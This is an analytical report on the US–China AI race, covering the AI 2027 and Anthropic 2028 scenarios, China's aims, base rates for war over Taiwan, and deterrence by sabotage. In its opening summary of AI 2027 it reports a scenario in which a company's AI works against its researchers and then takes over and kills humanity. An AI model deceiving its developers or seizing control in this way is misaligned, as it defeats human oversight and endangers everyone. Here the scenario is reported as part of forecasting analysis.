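The best-known example is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a leading American AI company and its Chinese rival, which steals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of one of the company's best systems in early 2027. Later that year, researchers find evidence that the company's newest AI is working against them, while the Chinese project is only a couple of months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and AI eventually takes over and kills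 humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system, and the US government gives it the compute of its American competitors so that it can slow down without losing its lead.

The group defended the story's treatment of China in a follow-up essay, *Why America Wins*, which assumed that China would trail by three to six months through 2028. In 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and the group expected these shares to hold through 2027. Despite this fivefold advantage, the gap in the story is small because American chips are spread across many companies, while China starts pooling its chips in 2026. A single Chinese national project ends up with 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15–20% for the leading American company.

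That is an advantage of only 1.5 or 2 to 1. At the growth rate implied by IFP's figures, it would be worth two to three months, around the bottom of the range the group assumed.

Some of these claims can already be checked against events. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, slightly larger than the group assumed. The compute shares remain fairly accurate, although China is receiving a smaller share of new chips than it has of existing ones. However, China has not pooled its compute. 80,000 Hours describes several technology giants and a handful of start-ups, each training its own models. The scenario was therefore close on the gap partly for the wrong reason. It expected a national project to keep China near the frontier, but distillation seems to explain much of why the gap has stayed small.

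AI 2027 places the theft of the weights in 2027, so nobody can grade that prediction yet. Opinions conflict on the pace of AI progress. Thezvi thinks METR's findings put the world several months ahead of AI 2027, while Naam argues that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of the real-world tasks AI can complete. Both could be right, since METR's figure is based mostly on benchmarks and Naam uses data on work inside companies.

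The forecast for China also depends on when AI begins rapidly improving itself and how strictly export controls are enforced. The group expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if controls were weak, but thought that strict controls could preserve a strong lead until 2035 or later. It conceded that China would be in a strong position if rapid self-improvement did not begin until the 2030s. Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about China's chips, but he helped write AI 2027, so his agreement is not independent support.

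*Why America Wins* comes from a group that worries most about AI escaping human control and would prefer an international agreement to a race, though the title may suggest otherwise. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that even a purely American slowdown would slow China, because China would have less to copy and steal.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

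Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has tightened export controls and stopped most distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open or sold China more chips. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy, armed forces and hacking operations.

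The large lead Anthropic expects depends on a feedback loop in which extra compute produces better algorithms, especially as AI systems do more of the research. The paper cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At IFP's growth rate, that ratio alone amounts to a lead of about 11 months, slightly less than the bottom of Anthropic's range. A loop that favours whoever has more chips could account for the rest. The paper makes a good case that such a loop could exist but does not estimate its strength.

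In the near-parity world, China would be a few months behind in 2028, which is roughly where it is now. Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" when it published the paper. But the models would be more powerful by 2028, and a few months could matter far more if AI can by then find and exploit software flaws on a huge scale or do most of the research on its successors.

Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends. Limits on chips would hold back its Chinese competitors, a law against distillation would protect its products from copying, and government support for American AI exports would help it find customers abroad. This doesn't make its analysis wrong, and people with no stake in the company also think compute is China's main constraint. But it is a reason to check which futures the paper leaves out. An American company doesn't lose control of its own AI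 in either of the paper's two worlds, though that is the central danger in AI 2027. The paper also doesn't consider a world in which Washington tightens the controls and the gap stays at seven months anyway.

The paper gives no probability for either world, and readers can easily supply one that is too high. Detailed stories are easier to imagine than vague ones, and people tend to think events are likely when they can easily imagine them. But each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written. For example, AI 2027 puts China's national project at a particular nuclear power plant, but the project could be somewhere else, or there could be no such project, as in 2026.

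Multiplying the steps' probabilities helps to correct for this. For America to gain a lead of 12 months or more in the way Anthropic describes, Washington must close the loopholes on chips, the defences against distillation must hold, Chinese labs must fail to find another way to keep up, and the American advantage in compute must turn into better algorithms. If each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened (an invented number), the chance of all four would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The other 76% includes both the near-parity world and leads of eight to 11 months, which neither of Anthropic's stories describes.

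## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

The Chinese government is probably not racing to build superintelligence yet. It has directed most of its AI targets and money towards using AI throughout the economy. However, several Chinese companies say they want to go much further, and the state has watched them more closely since early 2025. Benchmark scores are weak evidence of Beijing's aims, because a Chinese company that only wanted to sell coding tools would also try to catch up with Claude.

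### What Beijing has asked for

The Chinese government's main AI programme is AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, launched in August 2025. Its targets are more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) describes wide adoption as the programme's central organising principle. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, healthcare and government, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di similarly contrasts an American quest for a breakthrough with a practical Chinese path.

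Translation can make China's aims look more ambitious than they are. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen officials, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators translate this as "general AI" or "artificial general intelligence", but Luong explains that in Chinese documents the term means broadly capable AI, which need not match human intelligence.

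China's AI spending is consistent with the view that it isn't racing to build superintelligence. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion, a ratio of almost 9 to 1. Another estimate puts China's investment at $98 billion, which would reduce the ratio to less than 4 to 1. The largest American training run on Luong's list for 2025 used about 33 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one.

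But low spending could reflect a shortage of chips and capital, and Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a preference or a necessity. Cases where Beijing turned down compute it could have had are better evidence. For example, it discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200s. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that technical problems then delayed the model. A government trying to reach superintelligence as soon as possible would be unlikely to do either, but one preparing for a long race might, because it would want chips that Washington cannot cut off.

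### Signs of larger ambitions

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in a 2024 interview that the company was aiming for AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Wu may be sincere, but talking about superintelligence also helps Alibaba sell cloud services. Chan puts Alibaba's planned AI investment at more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, compared with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025. Alibaba could not outspend its American rivals without a lot of state help.

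The state did take more interest in these companies after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Xi Jinping invited Liang to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs that February, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported soon after that officials had told AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Chan describes China's push for its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like", and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls. These steps suggest that the government considers AI strategically important, but they don't show that it is trying to build superintelligence. Robotics is one of the main targets of its new $138 billion venture capital fund.

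China's armed forces want AI too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the military hopes AI will help it make decisions faster than its adversaries (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. Even if that is true, the military can still use their models. Reuters found in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military procurement notices from that year mentioned DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. Faster targeting and planning would make China more dangerous in a war without bringing it much closer to superintelligence.

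A move towards secrecy would be more worrying. Alibaba took a small step in that direction by releasing its larger Qwen 4 model only to paying customers, although the desire to earn money is enough to explain that choice. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They judge that China is not obviously behaving in public as if it wants to reach superintelligence first.

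Counting chips can't rule out a secret Chinese project to build superintelligence. A project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need less than 4% of the 2.8 million that China probably has, and the uncertainty in that total is far larger than 4%. However, it would need almost as much compute as all of China's known frontier training, and many of the country's best researchers would have to stop publishing.

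Suppose a forecaster starts with a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) that Beijing is already sprinting towards superintelligence. If a government that isn't sprinting is three times as likely to discourage H200 purchases as one that is, this evidence lowers the odds to 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. Both inputs are guesses, but something like 10% seems reasonable.

### How China answered the calls to slow down

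Amodei published his proposal for pacing on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported a slowdown. Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to develop AI together but didn't say whether China would slow down.

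State media focused on the essay's passages about China. The *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI (quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). Three days later, the *Global Times* reported that Chinese experts believed Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate shared the aim of containing China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

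*China Daily*, another state newspaper, was just as suspicious of Anthropic's motives but more open to the substance of its call to slow AI development. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the newspaper said China and the United States should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, and pointed to their planned dialogue on AI safety. The article adds that Chinese regulators have themselves warned that AI may escape human control.

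Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, may have given the most revealing response. In an essay published the day after Amodei's, he warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale, which threatened China's critical infrastructure (KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). He also feared for China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he wanted China to speed up building a system for managing AI risks. His fears could support either caution or a race, because a security minister who thinks American models can break into Chinese power grids has reason to want both limits on such models and similar models for China.

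In his July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and that the faster it advances, the more promptly countries must improve their safeguards against losing control. Xinhua's official English summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), includes the first point but omits the second. In November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

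Xi did not argue for slowing down in the July speech. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others. He also did not mention AGI or superintelligence. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system, as one would expect from a leader who sees AI mainly as a source of growth and influence.

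Xi's words are at least plausible, because the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear an AI that nobody can control. But a speech is weak evidence of what a government will do. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### Why the fear of China persists

Qian argues that the fear of losing to China has become largely psychological. Benchmarks keep showing an American lead, so people look for hidden Chinese advantages that might soon reverse it.

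The case for a Chinese advantage in talent rests on the country's many science graduates and on prominent returnees, such as Moonshot's chief executive Yang Zhilin and Tencent's chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu. Chan says Chinese researchers have made up as much as half of the researchers at a leading AI conference. But most Chinese researchers who go to America stay, and Qian reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American labs and have fewer chips for experiments. A harsher American immigration policy could weaken America's advantage, though Qian doubts it would do so quickly enough to affect a slowdown.

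Cheap, abundant power helps China run less efficient chips, though it can't replace missing ones. Qian also points out that China has less electricity per person, but that is a weaker argument because a data centre needs spare power in one place.

**Data.** Qian disputes the common assumption that surveillance and state access to data give China an advantage. She says that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, that apps such as WeChat are closed to outside crawlers, and that Chinese companies have little incentive to share data. General text also matters less now that, according to a projection she cites, pretraining takes only about 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute. Luong argues more convincingly that China has an advantage in the specialised data its factories and robots produce, which American companies can't easily obtain. This data could help China build better robots,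 but it would be much less useful for an AI that researches AI.

China's claim is strongest on adoption. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that the company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) repeats a Chinese figure of over 80% adoption in major industries. That figure is hard to interpret, since a factory with one chatbot might count. Qian replies that much of what people cite is not critical to frontier progress. Free downloads, for instance, earn little money for chips.

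Qian's argument is persuasive for a slowdown of months or a couple of years. But over a decade, China's larger supply of graduates, electricity and factories could matter a lot, especially if it solves its chip problem.

### Rivals that governments misjudged

American officials have overestimated a rival before. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead in missiles that could reach the United States. In 1960 the Air Force, which stood to receive much of the money for new American missiles, expected the Soviet Union to have 200 of them by mid-1961. The CIA expected 150, and the Army and Navy expected 50. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four, so the 1960 estimates were about 12 to 50 times too high.

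The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the German army was funding research on it by 1939. But in early 1942 the army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Germany spent the equivalent of about $2 million on nuclear research, a thousandth of the $2 billion America spent. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned from the Manhattan Project because the original reason for the work had gone, but the project continued and tested its first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

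The United States made the opposite mistake with the first Soviet atomic bomb, which came sooner than it expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. The test took place on 29 August 1949. CIA analysts still didn't know about it on 20 September, when they repeated their estimate. Soviet scientists had saved time by copying the American design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had given them. In the mid-1960s, having learned from the missile gap, American analysts also repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

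A handful of famous cases can't show which error is more common. The overestimates came from assuming that a rival would do everything it could, and the 1949 mistake came from underrating how much a rival could copy. Both errors could apply to China today, which may want superintelligence less than Americans fear and may be able to follow the US to it faster than they expect. Analysts can now download and test many of China's best models, a big advantage over analysts in 1960, but they have no such test for Beijing's intentions.

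### How a race could start by mistake

A security dilemma can start a race that neither country wants, because neither can be sure that the other's precautions are defensive. Suppose each government values the possible outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 7 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival is racing, holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 7(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Holding back is better when *p* is below 60%. At 50% both governments hold back, and at 70% both race, although each would have preferred mutual restraint. Talk of a race can therefore start one by raising *p* above 60%.

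Reassurance works only if governments prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 7, each would race whatever it believed about the other. Rendall and colleagues argue that the danger of losing control of superintelligence makes winning much less attractive than it looks, which is a reason to think 7 is closer to the truth. But leaders who don't believe in that danger might act as if racing alone were worth 12.

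The United States has given China several reasons to raise its estimate of *p*. In 2024 the commission that later published Luong's paper recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. The Cairo Review article also blames export controls.

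The evidence for this is strongest in chips. Chan says American restrictions, first on Huawei and then on AI chips in 2022 and 2023, greatly sped up China's chip programme. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41% of it. China had already planned in 2014 to lead the world in chips by 2030, so the controls accelerated an existing effort. Making chips at home also doesn't by itself mean that China is racing to build superintelligence.

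Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but possibly to speed up Chinese chipmaking later, so the case for them is stronger if decisive AI arrives soon. The controls also make cooperation harder to arrange. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing while Washington restricts China's access to compute.

### Planning for a capable rival

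Many people who favour competing with China would accept most of this but say it changes little. Governments can change their aims much faster than they can build chip factories, so a cautious planner looks at what a rival could do. The history of the Soviet bomb supports their view too. Stalin had only a small atomic programme during the war, but two weeks after Hiroshima he ordered a crash effort under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and had a bomb four years later. Chinese leaders who now doubt that superintelligence is possible might change their minds as soon as an American company built it, or once they saw convincing evidence that one was about to.

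This argument justifies some kinds of preparation, but not all. Better security against theft, for example, protects the United States whether or not China is racing, without threatening anyone. A national project to reach superintelligence first would also prepare the United States for a Chinese race, but it would make one more likely.

China's aims would matter much more if America paused frontier AI development than if it continued. If American companies keep going at full speed, Chinese companies will probably follow several months behind for commercial reasons alone, whatever Xi thinks about superintelligence. If America paused, they would soon have much less to follow, and China could take the lead only by paying for the expensive experiments itself. Forecasters should therefore expect an American pause to slow China's progress if they think China is only following, but not if they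 think it is already racing.

The clearest reasons to raise the 10% estimate would be Beijing pooling several companies' chips in a single project or telling companies to buy every foreign chip they can get. Other good reasons would be leading researchers disappearing from conferences or several companies withholding their best models even from paying customers. So far China has not pooled its chips, and its policy on H200s is evidence against raising the estimate.

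## What do base rates say about war, or an attack on a rival's AI projects?

Base rates suggest a 4–13% chance that the United States and China will fight a war within five years. A forecaster's estimate within that range depends mostly on whether they think nuclear weapons have made such wars rarer. The closest precedent for bombing a rival's AI data centres is an attack on a nuclear programme, and no country is known to have openly attacked the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed rival in peacetime. Covert sabotage is more plausible, but cases are much harder to count.

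### Allison's 16 rivalries

The best-known base rate comes from Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, whose team searched the past 500 years for cases in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Allison calls this pattern Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015) lists 16 of these rivalries, 12 of which ended in war. China is now the rising power, so a simple reading of the count gives a 75% chance of war.

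That figure means little without a time period. Suppose it applies to a rivalry lasting 50 years, with the same risk *r* every year. The chance of 50 years without war is then

(1 − *r*)^50 = 0.25

which makes *r* about 2.7% a year, or 13% over five years. But 50 years is a guess. The Ottomans and the Habsburgs fought on and off from 1526 to 1699, while France and the Habsburgs were at war within a few years of the election that alarmed the French king. Spreading the 75% over 20 years gives 6.7% a year, and spreading it over 100 years gives 1.4%.

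In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania accuses Allison of unclear definitions, omitted variables and selection bias. Allison's case file treats Sweden's part in the Thirty Years' War as a rising power's challenge to the Habsburgs, but that was also a religious war, and Sweden had money from other Protestant states and from France. As for selection bias, historians notice a rivalry when it leads to a crisis, so a list of famous rivalries probably leaves out some countries that rose without much trouble.

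The sample is also small, and the cases are not independent, since the Habsburgs appear in three of the first four. Even if they were independent, 12 wars in 16 cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Allison's book lists the complaint about sample size among seven "straw men", which Hanania takes as an admission that the work might not survive statistical scrutiny.

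The most important omitted variable is nuclear weapons. Twelve of Allison's 14 rivalries from before 1945 ended in war, but neither of the two since then did. Those two are the Cold War and the rise of Germany since the 1990s alongside its allies, Britain and France. Two cases can't establish a new rate, but they are the only ones that involve nuclear-armed states.

### Other ways to count

Counting wars between great powers avoids having to decide who was rising. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* counts about two per century over the past 500 years, or 2% a year. It counts none since 1945. At 2% a year, the chance of going 80 years without one would be about 20%, so the gap is some evidence that the risk has fallen, but not strong evidence.

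A forecaster can use the same evidence to combine two theories. Suppose that in 1945 it seemed equally likely that the annual risk would stay at 2% or that nuclear weapons would cut it to 0.5%. The chance of 81 peaceful years is 19% under the first theory and 67% under the second. After 81 peaceful years, the second theory has a 77% chance of being right, and the average of the two risks, weighted by each theory's chance of being right, is about 0.8% a year.

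American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate the chance of a rare event, adds one to the number of times it happened and two to the number of years, then divides the first by the second. One war in 81 years gives (1 + 1) / (81 + 2), or 2.4% a year. Excluding Korea, perhaps because China was poor and had no nuclear weapons, halves the estimate to 1 / 83, or 1.2% a year.

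Rivals that both have nuclear weapons are a closer match. A rough count could include five pairs: the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia since 1949, the United States and China since 1964, China and the Soviet Union or Russia since 1964, and India with Pakistan and with China since 1998. Together these add up to about 257 years, with one small war, between India and Pakistan in 1999. Laplace's rule gives a 0.8% chance of war per year for each pair. Counting the Soviet–Chinese border fighting of 1969 as a war would raise this to 1.2%.

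| Reference class | Chance of war per year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Allison's rivalries, spread over 50 years | 2.7% | 13% |
| United States and China since 1945, with Korea | 2.4% | 11% |
| All great powers over 500 years | 2.0% | 10% |
| United States and China since 1945, without Korea | 1.2% | 6% |
| Nuclear-armed rivals | 0.8% | 4% |

The estimates from these classes are much closer when they cover the same period. Allison's 75% is more than 60 times the 1.2%, but it covers 50 years rather than one. Over five years, Allison's rate gives only about twice the risk. The world wars appear in both Allison's list and the count of great-power wars, so agreement between those two classes adds little evidence. The 2% a year covers war between any two great powers. If the United States and China accounted for half of that risk, their share would be 1% a year.

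Nuclear weapons explain most of the remaining difference. They make war far more destructive, and nuclear-armed states have usually kept their clashes from escalating. But 80,000 Hours describes several Cold War close calls, including one in 1962 when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban Missile Crisis, so nuclear-armed rivals may have been partly lucky. A starting point of 1.2% a year, or 6% over five years, gives substantial weight to nuclear deterrence while allowing that it can fail.

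The political scientist Bear Braumoeller told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that he had found no long-term decline in war on any measure he tried, although other statistical work finds that conventional wars have become rarer since about 1950. He was more worried about escalation. He calculated that if people keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is a 13% chance that at least one in the next hundred years will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle. That is about one war in 360. A war between the United States and China would be far more likely than the average war to grow that large.

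### Do arms races lead to war?

Research on arms races offers another reference class, but it needs to be used with care. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that occurred during an arms race, and in only three of the other 71. If the AI rivalry counted as an arms race, any future crisis would seem extremely dangerous.

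But Wallace had split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries, so most of his evidence came from a few enormous wars. In 1983, Paul Diehl counted each war once and used a different measure of military build-up. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that ten of his 13 wars had no mutual build-up beforehand. Arms races also tend to occur between countries that already expect to fight, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the weapons caused the war.

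An AI race doesn't fit either dataset well, because most of the spending is commercial. The research is a reason to raise the estimate a little if a crisis begins while both governments are rapidly building AI weapons, but not to replace a 6% base rate with Wallace's 82%.

### What forecasters and officials expect over Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. China claims the island, and the United States arms it but has long declined to say whether it would defend the island. For years, American planning centred on 2027. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the region, said China wanted to be ready to invade within six years, and the idea that it might act by 2027 became known as the "Davidson window" (Yang 2026, *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan*). People often treated 2027 as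 the date of an invasion, rather than the date by which China wanted to be ready for one.

American intelligence agencies now reject that reading. Their March 2026 annual threat assessment found that China had no plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no "fixed timeline" for taking control of it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). The agencies believed Chinese officials knew that a landing would be extremely difficult and could easily fail.

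By October, US officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Xi's anti-corruption campaign had delayed military preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on a commission that used to have seven. Beijing was also waiting for Taiwan's 2028 election, which might produce a friendlier government. The officials expect the danger to rise if the ruling party wins a fourth term.

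China has gone to war poorly prepared before, so its poor preparation now is only partly reassuring. Hobepappel (2026), in a brief for the Estonian think tank ICDS, points out that China sent light infantry against much stronger American forces in Korea in 1950, and fought India in 1962 just after a catastrophic famine. In both cases its leaders saw an immediate threat. Hobepappel therefore expects Xi to hold back in the coming years as long as Taiwan doesn't declare independence or cross another of Beijing's red lines.

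Public forecasts have been higher than the official assessments suggest. In about autumn 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus answering casens's question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) gave a 2% chance by 2026 and a 15% chance by 2028. The 15% figure implies a risk of roughly 5% or 7% a year, depending on whether "by 2028" means the end or the start of that year. A much smaller group gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade by 2030.

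Neither figure is a forecast of war between the United States and China, because the United States might stay out. If it had a 50% chance of fighting (an invented number), an invasion risk of 5–7% a year would mean a 2.5–3.5% annual risk of war. In June 2023, Metaculus forecast a 17% chance of war between the two countries before 2035, which is about 1.6% a year or 8% over five years. That is well within the range of the base rates.

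The official assessments can be turned into a similar estimate. Suppose the chance of an invasion is 1% in 2027 and 3% in each of the next four years. The chance of at least one by the end of 2031 is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.97^4, or 12%. If we again assume that America fights half the time, the chance of a US–China war over an invasion is 6%. Adding a percentage point for a clash over a blockade or an accident at sea brings the total to 7%. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that the five-year risk may not be negligible even if officials are right about 2027.

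### How should AI change the estimate?

Most of Allison's cases predate electricity, so it is reasonable to adjust the base rate. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to adjust it upwards and some to adjust it downwards.

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives both countries another reason to care who controls it. How this affects the risk of war is unclear. An invasion would probably stop production, which would hurt both economies. But American companies depend on Taiwan for their best AI chips, while export controls already keep most of those chips from China. China would therefore lose less AI computing power than the United States would, and a Chinese leader who feared an American breakthrough might see that as an advantage.

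A decisive lead creates what political scientists call a commitment problem. Suppose American AI seemed likely to neutralise China's nuclear deterrent within two years. Washington could promise not to exploit its advantage, but Beijing would have no way to enforce the promise later, so it might prefer to fight while it still could. Rendall and colleagues mention fears that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. They also cite James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Even if he is right, fear of these methods could make governments quicker to shoot in a crisis.

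Uncertainty about the balance of power can make a peaceful bargain impossible. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100 to each, each believes it has a 60% chance of winning a war, and war would do each of them damage worth 5. Neither will accept a settlement worth less than 55, and because the two demands add up to 110, no settlement satisfies both. If the damage to each were 30, both would accept anything above 30, and many deals would be possible. AI makes the first case more likely because it is harder to count than missiles, and because a hidden cyberattack may already have disabled the other side's weapons. But a nuclear war would do so much damage that two governments could misjudge the balance badly and still prefer a deal.

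Faster military decisions leave less time to correct mistakes. In the 1962 incident, the pilot realised his error and turned back before Soviet and American fighters met. An automated system might have acted before he did so. Rendall and colleagues worry particularly about a weaker nuclear power that hands launch decisions to AI because it fears losing its weapons in a first strike. They note that the Soviet Union had already built a system, "Dead Hand", that partly automated retaliation.

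AI could also lower the risk. It might give leaders better information, help inspectors check that a rival is keeping an agreement, and be less prone to anger or panic than people. And if most leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, they are unlikely to start a war to prevent it. That could change quickly if one country's AI began to visibly improve itself at an alarming rate.

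Forecasters can easily count these factors more than once. Suppose a forecaster starts at 7% over five years and decides that Taiwan's chips, fear of a decisive lead, faster decisions and uncertainty each multiply the odds of war by 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by about five, which raises the probability from 7% to 28%. But the four factors would often act through the same crisis. A Chinese leader who attacked Taiwan because of its chips would probably be doing so out of fear of an American lead, so treating these as separate causes counts part of the risk twice.

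The starting figure may also already include some of the adjustment. People who estimated the chance of a war over Taiwan in 2025 knew about its chip factories and the AI rivalry. Raising their estimate to account for chips would count chips twice, whereas a rate calculated from wars since 1500 doesn't include them. A single adjustment for everything AI might add to the risk is safer. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 turns 7% into about 8%, which seems a fair central estimate for the next five years. Anything from 4% to 15% would be defensible.

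### Would rivals sabotage a bid for superintelligence?

A country that feared its rival's AI might try to damage the project without starting a war. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat could keep the peace, because no state would try to build superintelligence if it expected to be sabotaged. They reasoned that a state close to superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it could control the system, so rivals would sabotage the project before it got that far. Data centres are large, fixed and dependent on power and cooling, which makes them far easier to damage than to build.

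They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return. They describe methods ranging from spying and covert interference with training, through open cyberattacks on data centres and power supplies, to missile strikes. They want governments to make these steps clear to each other, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of their projects to be reassured.

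Simple arithmetic shows why the mildest methods are the most plausible. Let *d* be the chance that the rival's project would give it decisive power, and *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent this. Let *e* be the chance that sabotage leads to nuclear war. Sabotage is worthwhile if

*d* × *s* × (harm of losing) > *e* × (harm of nuclear war).

Suppose *d* is 20% and *s* is 30%. A missile strike with a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war then makes sense only if the government thinks losing the race would be at least 1.7 times as bad as that war. Covert sabotage with a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war makes sense even if the government thinks losing would be only a sixth as bad as the war.

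There may be no clear moment, comparable to a missile launch, at which ordinary AI development becomes a bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors focus on the point at which AI begins to run its own research and improve itself. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would know much less, so it might wait for certainty and act too late, or act on a rumour and attack an ordinary product. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that MAIM needs changes before it would meet the conditions for deterrence.

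The targets of an attack on China's AI projects could be hard to find, because China's chips are spread among many companies and several countries, and a secret project might need only a small fraction of them. Developers can also copy a trained model to another site in advance, and bombs cannot destroy an algorithm that researchers already know. An attack might therefore delay a project by only a few months. But the argument made by Hendrycks and his co-authors doesn't require sabotage to work perfectly. If the two countries are seven months apart, a delay of a few months would matter a great deal.

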